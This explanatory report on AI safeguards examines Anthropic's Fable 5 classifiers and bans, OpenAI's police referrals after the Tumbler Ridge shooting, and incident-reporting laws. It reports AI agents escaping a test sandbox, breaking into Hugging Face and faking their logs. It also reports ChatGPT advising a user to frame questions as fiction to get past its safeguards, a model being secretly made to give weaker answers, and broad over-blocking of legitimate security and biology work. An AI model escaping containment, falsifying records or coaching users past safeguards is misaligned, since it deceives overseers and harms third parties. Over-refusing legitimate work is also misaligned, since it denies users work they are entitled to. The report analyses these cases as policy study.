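Blocking one answer does little against someone who spreads an attack over many conversations, so Anthropic also looks for misuse afterwards. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. It states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved and whether Claude refused, and gives a priority score for human review. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the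 conversation.

On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These numbers measure agreement with another AI system, so they don't account for any kind of misuse that both systems miss.

A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for blocking, since it is 20 times the share of traffic that the production classifiers refused. It is more reasonable for a ranked list that people read from the top. A million harmless conversations would still add about 10,000 false flags, and whether reviewers could cope would depend on how well the priority score sorted the flags.

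### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Selected organisations got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

Many of the mistaken flags were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company expects to be harmless but blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In biology, the company blocked almost everything because a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

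In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorted requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Treatment at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until the company can verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
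| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The second row describes much of a security professional's daily work. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* reports security researchers' complaints that even simple code analysis set off the filters. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad. The classifiers also read files, search results and other material the model uses, so a document can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

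Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the weaker model. This figure isn't directly comparable to a refusal rate of 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many requests. If each session had 50 requests and the classifiers independently flagged 0.1% of requests, about 5% of sessions would include a switch.

One safeguard deliberately weakened Fable's answers to some requests about developing AI models without telling the user. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, Fortune (2026) reported. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or make clear that it won't. Users can't complain about a false positive they don't know about, so the company would also have lost its easiest way of finding its mistakes. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* now lists a narrow set of these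 tasks among those that cause a visible switch to another model.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's tests found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could do the same. The company nonetheless trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

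This resembles defensive reporting by banks. By Anthropic's account, the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, yet the company accepted more false positives to close it. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the bypass, but the tests on weaker models support its view. It was also under far more pressure than a bank that fears a possible fine, because it could not sell the product at all.

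### What Anthropic adjusted

In August Anthropic retrained its biology classifier with a rewritten constitution that described harmless uses in more detail. In its tests, biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85%. If users' questions were otherwise similar, at most about 15% of the earlier switches involved questions the company still wanted to block. Questions about symptoms, test results and schoolwork now mostly go through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, Opus 5.

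Fable 5.1 followed in September, with about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in the coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the drop to a policy change that lets users search for software flaws but not write exploits for them. Two months earlier, Anthropic had trained a classifier to stop Fable from finding flaws in the way Amazon had shown. A "false positive" here can therefore be a classifier misreading a request, which requires better training, or a rule forbidding a harmless activity, which requires only a rule change.

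With Fable 5.2, blocked requests fell by 55% in early tests. Anthropic maintains that this did not weaken the safeguards (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). These cuts cannot simply be multiplied together, because they count different things. They are also all relative, so a 60% cut could take the share of harmless requests blocked from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%.

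Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model gives any answer, to make repeated attacks on the safeguards expensive. It does this only in biology, copying and AI development, where its false positive rates are lowest, so the rate for cybersecurity must be higher.

Commercial pressure probably contributed to these changes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. An AI developer's customers notice a visible block at once and can take their business elsewhere, whereas bank customers can't put the same pressure on a bank when their transactions lead to a secret report.

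### Bans, appeals and reversals

A ban is a much heavier penalty than a weaker answer. Anthropic publishes the number of bans every six months, together with the number of appeals and of bans it reversed:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
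| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals. At the time, it described these as bans for breaking its usage policy. Its report for the second half of 2025 also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported countries as reasons for bans, so the later totals may cover more kinds of ban.

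The 0.37% of bans reversed in early 2026 may understate the share that were wrong. A wrongly banned user may not bother to appeal, especially if opening another account is easier, and an appeal can fail because the reviewer repeats the original mistake. Any estimate of wrongful bans therefore depends heavily on how many wrongly banned users appeal and how often their appeals succeed. The table below assumes that all 42,000 reversals corrected mistakes, and the figures in its first two columns are invented.

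| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Implied wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 93,000 | 0.8% |
| 20% | 70% | 300,000 | 2.6% |
| 5% | 50% | 1.7 million | 15% |

Some reversals may also be second chances for people who did break the rules, which would lower these estimates. If a few operators opened millions of fake accounts and never appealed, the reversal rate would look low even if the company treated real people badly.

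The rise in successful appeals from 3.3% to 10.6% is also unclear in meaning, since Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become better at admitting them. A developer could measure wrongful bans directly by having new reviewers examine a random sample of banned accounts without knowing which had appealed.

### Verified access for professionals

The same request can be routine from one person and alarming from another. Researchers developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom, so a question about venom toxins may come from a drug developer or a poisoner. Banks have a similar problem with large cash deposits, which are normal for a restaurant and odd for a student. They find out who each customer is and apply more scrutiny where the risk is higher.

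Anthropic has begun to do this through two programmes. The Cyber Verification Program gives vetted defenders access to models with reduced cyber safeguards, and the Life Sciences Verification Program gives researchers a version of Mythos 5.1 suited to professional biology. Other safeguards stay in place, so an approved biologist does not also get help with hacking.

Verifying some users can also improve the monitoring of people who never apply for verification. Suppose classifiers flag 1,000 requests, 990 from professionals and ten from attackers. If 900 of the professionals' requests move to a verified programme, reviewers have only 100 flags to read, and precision rises from 1% to 10% without any change to the classifier.

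The other 90 requests come from professionals who did not or could not get verified, and they look more suspicious than before because they now share a shorter list with the same ten attackers. This group probably includes freelance security researchers, students and scientists without an institution. Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)* offers expanded access to "vetted research organizations". The life sciences programme was still invite-only in September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Mythos 5.1 was then available only to certain US organisations, though Anthropic planned to add more groups and other countries.

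This objection is serious but not decisive. Anthropic says that both individuals and organisations can qualify for Mythos 5.1. People without access still get answers from a fairly capable model, whereas customers whose bank drops them may have no account. The exclusion will matter more if the gap between the public and restricted versions grows. A developer could exclude fewer people by accepting evidence of past work, such as software flaws that a freelancer has responsibly reported, instead of an employer's name.

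Verified users also need some monitoring. A criminal who steals an approved account, or a dishonest employee who already has one, will face fewer blocks than an unverified user.

### Whether there is an alert flood

Public evidence shows that the conditions for an alert flood exist at Anthropic, but not that one has happened. Reviewing 11.4 million bans for ten minutes each would have taken 1.9 million hours, or the work of about 2,000 people for six months, so software probably decided most of them with little or no human review. That is reasonable for a batch of obviously fake accounts but riskier when the decision depends on what a user meant. Appeals are more manageable, since about 75 people could have spent ten minutes on each in the same period.

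Automatic blocking also makes a flood harder to recognise. Excess alerts from a bank's software pile up for staff to review, but when Fable's classifiers flagged too much, the requests went to a weaker model. No queue formed, and the burden fell on users. A flood in the strict sense could still occur in later monitoring, where software flags conversations for people to read.

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. The misuse seems to have gone unnoticed because those methods raised no alert, rather than because reviewers had too many alerts to check, so hiring more reviewers would not have helped.

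Outsiders can't easily check any of this. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Some withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would keep the data for 30 days. Anthropic's new arrangement for business customers solves the privacy problem by storing the data on the customer's systems, where the customer does any human review by default. But this divides the alerts among many companies, so even Anthropic may find it harder to tell whether people are reading them.

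A developer could help settle the question by publishing how many alerts reach human reviewers, how many of those are still unopened after a week, and what share of the opened alerts lead to action. Publishing these figures would not reveal how its classifiers work.

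## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and AI developers' reports to police

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account without telling them. On February 10, 2026 the account's owner, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

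Accounts differ on how OpenAI reached its decision in June 2025. British Columbia sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a US federal court in September 2026. The province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays a *Guardian* report. The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI told the Canadian government about a human review but mentioned no disagreement.

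The shooter's conversations with ChatGPT would help to settle the matter, but British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*). *Mother Jones* reported in September that ChatGPT had vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. The timing of those conversations matters a great deal because reviewers in June 2025 could not have considered anything she wrote later.

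### OpenAI's old and new tests for a referral

Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", then the company's threshold for a referral. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases.

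Someone who names a school, mentions a gun and gives a date would meet both the old test and the new one. If a user keeps returning to descriptions of shootings and writes that he can't go on much longer, he might meet only the new test, because he has named no target, weapon or date.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to police if the company discovered it today. That is an important admission, but OpenAI made it knowing what the user later did. A better test of the new criteria would be to mix her June 2025 conversations with those of a hundred other banned users and ask experts who did not recognise the conversations which accounts they would refer.

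The letter also committed OpenAI to:

- set up direct points of contact with Canadian police;
- direct users in distress to help in their own country or region;
- get better at detecting banned users who open new accounts;
- periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.

In its policy post of April 28, 2026, OpenAI added that staff investigate cases with signs of serious harm more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the risk. The company still tells the police only about an "imminent and credible" risk to others. The wording of the threshold has hardly changed, but reviewers can now accept weaker evidence that a case meets it.

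### More than 200 referrals in three months

On October 30 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives figures for two other kinds of contact with authorities:

| | Period in 2026 | Number | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals to law enforcement | July–September | Over 200 | About 15 |
| CyberTipline reports of child sexual exploitation | January–June | 126,597 | About 4,900 |
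| Emergency requests for user data from governments | January–June | 28 | About 1 |

OpenAI's reports to police are too few to be an alert flood. The company has 1.2 billion weekly users and referred about one in six million of them over the quarter, which is about 15 reports a week to police forces in more than one country. If one user in a million were planning violence, even a good classifier followed by a good second review could send the police about 13,000 reports a week.

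At this volume, missed cases are a more plausible worry than a flood of referrals. But the number of referrals alone can't show how many cases OpenAI misses, because it excludes the worrying conversations that reviewers read but did not refer.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, also notes that OpenAI did not disclose which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. The company promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to any particular statistics.

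OpenAI said that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". As evidence, it linked to two news stories, about a cyberstalking case in Florida and an arrest in Brazil. A company could presumably find two good examples among 200 referrals even if most were mistaken, and the Brazilian case is complicated.

### A Brazilian farmer held for 54 days

Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo who was accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody. On August 13 a court released him with an electronic tag and banned him from approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. These details come from Rijo's summary of a Kyrgyz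 news site's report, which cites the BBC.

If the dates are right, he went into custody around June 20, so OpenAI must have referred him before July. That would mean one of its two examples of the good done by its third-quarter referrals came from an earlier quarter.

This account is not enough to judge whether the referral saved a child or put an innocent man in jail. The lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators lacked evidence they needed. The same sentence can be a plan, an answer to a leading question or the next line of a story, and the replies often show which. A developer can send the police far more context than a bank can, but this helps only if it sends both sides of the conversation.

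The case also shows why a mistaken referral can do much more damage than a mistaken suspicious activity report. A bank's report may sit in a database for years without affecting the customer. Officers are supposed to act quickly on a warning about imminent violence, perhaps by searching a home or detaining someone, and the person reported may lose a job or access to a child before anyone establishes the facts. The danger is greater in countries where the police are violent or the courts are slow, which is one reason OpenAI should publish the countries involved. If half of its 200 referrals were wrong, about 100 people would have come under police suspicion in three months for something they were not planning, even though so few referrals would not burden the world's police forces.

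### Anthropic's referrals

The total number of Anthropic's referrals over violence is not known, but some individual cases are. The clearest involved the Florida woman who threatened to attack a sheriff's office with a gun. She named a target and a weapon, so her case came much closer to meeting OpenAI's old test than the Tumbler Ridge account seems to have.

Anthropic has also reported hacking, the copying of Claude's abilities and child abuse material to the authorities, but none of this shows how often it refers threats of violence or how many of those referrals are justified.

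### How well violent talk predicts violence

Professional threat assessors distinguish between making a threat and posing one. *The Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative* (Vossekuil, Fein and colleagues, 2002), a study for the US Secret Service and Department of Education, covered 37 attacks on American schools. In 81% of the attacks, at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning it. But only 17% of the attackers had directly threatened their targets beforehand.

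In *Guidelines for Student Threat Assessment*, Cornell, Sheras and colleagues (2004) started with threats instead of attacks, following 188 threats by students in 35 Virginia schools. Staff resolved 70% of them as "transient", meaning jokes, outbursts or figures of speech with no lasting intent. As far as the principals knew, no student carried out a threat, but the schools intervened in the serious cases, so a few of those threats might otherwise have ended in violence.

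The two findings are compatible because attacks are so rare. Most school attackers reveal something in advance, but hardly any students who talk about violence go on to attack. A reviewer in June 2025 would have seen the flagged conversations among many others from people who never hurt anyone, so the warning would have been less obvious than it seems after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

It is unclear whether conversations with a chatbot predict violence better or worse than threats made at school. People use chatbots to write thrillers, discuss the news and vent in private, which produces violent but harmless messages. But a chatbot may also receive practical questions about weapons and months of candid messages that no school counsellor would see. To find out, researchers would need to compare the conversations of people who later attacked with those of similar users who did not, and only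 the developers have that data.

Assessors usually give more weight to preparation, such as getting a weapon or studying a building, than to violent language. OpenAI's old test was similarly based on a target, means and timing. The new test can catch attackers who keep their preparations out of the conversation, but it relies more on violent language, which is a weaker sign.

The police may have evidence that the developer lacks. A frightening but vague conversation means more if officers have already been called to the same address or know that the user has a gun. This is a good argument for developers to refer some cases that they could not call credible on their own evidence, provided that the police check their records before they visit anyone. The Dutch system for bank reports works on the same idea, and its later trouble shows that the authorities need enough staff to check the reports.

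### What Bill C-34 would require

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026). After Tumbler Ridge there was pressure to make AI companies report dangerous users to the police. The bill does not do so. Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, a law professor's analysis of the text, describes what it contains instead:

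- Companies must disclose their criteria and processes, "if any", for notifying the police of content that suggests a risk of death or serious injury. They must also disclose how many notifications they made and in what circumstances.
- If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available.
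- A review after five years must consider whether to make companies notify the police.
- A new Digital Safety Commission could impose penalties of up to 3% of a company's global revenue or $10 million, whichever is greater.

The words "if any" allow a company to comply by disclosing that it has no process for telling the police. An opinion article, Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, predicts that companies will instead take the disclosure rule as encouragement to pass on sensitive conversations that the police might otherwise need a judge's permission to see. That could happen, because a company would not want to report that it made no referrals to the police in the year of a massacre. Similarly, US bank examiners can count a bank's reports much more easily than they can judge the reports' value. Parliament could reduce the pressure to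 make referrals by also requiring companies to publish how many the police found useful.

The duty to interrupt could have a larger effect than the disclosure rule. A company that faces a heavy penalty for failing to interrupt, and none for interrupting needlessly, will probably interrupt too often. For most users this would only be a nuisance. But a badly tuned classifier could flood crisis helplines, instead of the police, with novelists and angry teenagers. Helplines have limited staff, so people in real danger might have to wait.

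British Columbia wants to go further than the bill, and Sharma has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to create "a clear line to accountability" for AI companies. The justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies equally to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, also considers the change unnecessary, because existing offences and the new duties in C-34 would give prosecutors adequate tools (The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026)). The province's lawsuit asks for damages and for a court order to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, so an American judge could set referral rules that Canada's government chose to leave open.

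According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left by December 5 and will turn to amendments in the new year. The Liberals have a majority, so the bill is likely to pass in some form. Debate is mainly about its ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and its definition of hate speech, not about reports to the police.

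The disclosures will take longer. According to a Conservative MP cited in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026), the government estimates that it could take 12 to 18 months or more to appoint the commission and have it issue rules. Even if the bill becomes law in early 2027, Canadians may not see the first official referral figures until 2028, and the five-year review would not come before 2032.

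### Should the law require referrals?

The best reason for a legal duty to report is that a company should not decide alone, by its own standard, whether the police learn of a threat to someone's life. Its managers have to consider bad publicity and the loss of users, which should not affect the decision. If British Columbia's allegation is true, the staff who knew the case best wanted to report it and could not. A duty would also apply to developers that now refer nobody to the police.

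Whether a reporting duty would swamp the police, as opponents argue, depends on how broad it is. Suppose that Canada has 15 million weekly ChatGPT users and that the police spend four hours on each report. At OpenAI's present worldwide rate, the police would receive about ten reports a year. If the law made the company report one user in 100,000 every week, they would receive 150 reports a week, enough work for 15 full-time officers. At one user in 1,000, they would receive 15,000 a week and need 1,500 officers. The narrower duty would be a modest expense for a country with roughly 70,000 police officers. The broader one would flood the police with reports, nearly all of them about harmless people.

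OpenAI says its reviewers looked for credible and imminent planning in June 2025 and did not find it. A narrow law that required companies to report only such planning would have changed nothing unless the reviewers were wrong or their managers overruled them. A law broad enough to be certain to cover the Tumbler Ridge account would also cover many people who talk about violence and never commit it. People who want a legal duty to report because of this case therefore need to explain which other conversations it would cover.

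Even reports that the police could handle might discourage people from seeking help. Some evidence for this comes from therapy. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared US states that introduced laws on therapists' duty to warn potential victims at different times, and estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by 5%. The suggested reason is that potentially violent patients avoid treatment when they expect a therapist to report them. I find an effect that large hard to believe, since most killers are not in therapy, and states that passed such laws may have differed in other ways. A chatbot is also a poor substitute for treatment, so it may matter less if people stop confiding in one. But an effect in the same direction is plausible, and it could offset some of the benefit of a law meant to save lives.

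Supporters can reply that a narrow duty might not frighten many more people away, because OpenAI already reports some users and says so publicly. This reply is weaker for a broad duty, under which an ordinary angry remark could bring the police.

Mandatory reporting also raises privacy concerns. Geist argues that it would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and prefers requiring them to disclose their policies. OpenAI already scans conversations, but voluntary scanning is legally different from a search that the state has in effect ordered. The Department of Justice Canada's statement on the bill and constitutional rights, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. A duty to hand private conversations to the police would probably raise harder questions under that right than a duty to publish referral criteria.

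If Parliament creates a duty to report, it can take some guidance from the record of child-abuse reporting. It could apply the duty only after a human reviewer has found a serious threat, and punish deliberate failures rather than honest misjudgements. It would also have to require a reasonable amount of monitoring, or companies could avoid the duty by not looking. Such a law would be less likely to cause defensive reporting than the present threat of lawsuits, because companies would know in advance what they had to do to avoid liability. I think it would be worth having, but mainly as a minimum standard for careless developers rather than as a way to prevent another shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge.

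### Whether one miss has worked like a fine

Banks began to report more when fines for missed cases rose. The Tumbler Ridge shooting has given OpenAI a similar reason to report more, since it now faces several lawsuits over one account it did not refer, and a coroner's inquest is to examine the shooting (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general to provide update on legal options* (2026)). The province's allegation also makes it riskier for a manager to reject a referral that staff have recommended, because the disagreement could become evidence in court. A manager who approved a needless referral would not leave a similarly embarrassing record.

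The timing of OpenAI's response only partly fits this explanation. O'Leary wrote that the company had brought in outside experts to refine its criteria "several months ago" and had changed its referral protocol over the same period. At least some of that work must have begun before the shooting in February, so the shooting cannot explain those changes. It probably does explain the promises to Canada and the decision to keep revising the criteria.

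The limits on what ChatGPT will discuss are clearer evidence of defensive behaviour. Under the limits that OpenAI announced in October, ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking, even if the information is available elsewhere online. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that teenagers will lose practical information about weapons even if they have shown no sign of violent intent. ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence. These limits may prevent some harm, but OpenAI knows that they also affect many harmless users, including historians and students. They cost OpenAI less than referrals do, because nobody has to review each case.

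Researchers cannot yet test for defensive reporting in AI developers' referrals to police as they can in banks' reports. US banks' reports have been counted since 1996, so researchers can see what happened after the large fines. OpenAI has published only one rounded figure for one quarter, which does not show whether referrals rose from a year earlier. Even a steep rise would not prove that the company was protecting itself, because its old criteria for referral may have been too strict. Defensive reporting would become the more likely explanation if referrals rose while the share that police found credible fell, especially if developers without a publicised missed case showed no such change.

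OpenAI's first safety report will cover July to December 2026, when the new criteria were already in use. For the comparison, the company would also have to report its referrals for each quarter since the beginning of 2025 and what the police did with them.

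## Laws that require AI developers to report incidents

OpenAI chooses whether to tell the police about a dangerous user, but it has less choice about reporting some failures of its own models. California and the European Union require AI developers to report serious incidents to a public authority, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. These laws mostly cover what a model did or helped someone do, not what a user may be planning.

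California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and this causes death or injury.
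- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. In a single incident, more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the damage exceeds $1 billion. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

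The first three categories apply only after harm has occurred. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category until someone was hurt. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not qualify either, because it had fewer than 50 victims and advice about guns is not a kind of model behaviour that counts towards a catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act has the same four categories. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act differs from California's law mainly in its shorter deadline and higher fine for repeated violations, as set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

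The EU's AI Act defines incidents more broadly. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report any "serious incident" that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds a reporting deadline for each kind of harm.

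| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and code of practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Serious incidents; the code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Who reports to whom | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | Frontier developers to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Developers of "systemic-risk" models to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
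| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred; 24 hours for imminent risks | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty for silence | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
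| Penalty for an honest but needless report | None | None | None |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law, but officials may pass reports to other agencies | Much the same | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Feedback to the developer | None required; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | None required; yearly summary from 2028 | None required |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

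Both state laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but they allow fines only for companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. In New York, the reports will go to the department that also supervises banks' controls against money laundering.

The EU separately requires companies to report incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems to national authorities, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. The Commission's draft guidance on that duty, from September 2025, also covers indirect harm, for example when a doctor relies on an AI system's faulty reading of a scan.

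California has no official count of incident reports yet, because its first yearly summary is not due until 2027. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to the news site Mission Local. The summary may not settle this, since a year without reports could mean that nothing reportable happened or that companies did not report incidents they should have. OpenAI has filed at least one report in the EU, about an incident that tested all of these rules.

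### Who learned of the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to do so. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents; on-call staff let the test continue | None |
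| July 16 | Hugging Face tells the public about a break-in | Not under the AI incident laws |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible | None; voluntary |
| Late July | OpenAI says it has been in touch with police and other authorities | Not stated |
| August 10 | A California official says the incident was not reportable | SB 53 did not apply, in the state's view |
| By September 8 | OpenAI has filed a serious incident report in the EU | AI Act, though lawyers disagree about whether it applied |

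Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the June alert. Staff looked into it, but they may have taken it too lightly because they had seen so many false alarms. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell, because the independent investigators from METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A duty to report incidents that begins when the developer discovers them gives little protection if the developer's monitoring is that slow.

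Whether SB 53 required a report depends on the fourth category, deception, because nobody was hurt and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, split this category into three conditions:

1. The agents deceived OpenAI. This was unclear in July, when it was not public whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
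2. They did so outside a test designed to provoke the deception. This was arguably true, since OpenAI was testing their hacking ability.
3. The deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is the hardest condition to meet, because the actual harm was small and a disaster on the scale the law describes was still remote.

They conclude that the law arguably did not require a report. Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services agreed, telling a hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

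The first condition now looks more clearly met, because METR reported in late August that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is hard to describe as anything but deception. SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a company could become obliged to report weeks after the event, when it learns that its agents had hidden what they did. Lawyers could still dispute the third condition. A developer often has to investigate before it can know whether an incident is reportable, and under this definition the state may hear nothing until the investigation is over. Arnold and Llerena object that the law should not require this information in advance, because reporting is supposed to produce it.

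### What the European Commission asked

OpenAI may not have been required to file its incident report with the EU, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

The dispute concerns models that are still in development. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they are put on the market. Only one of the two models in the break-in was unreleased. If the agents had run on that model alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument for saying nothing, even though unreleased models are often the most capable and may have the fewest safeguards.

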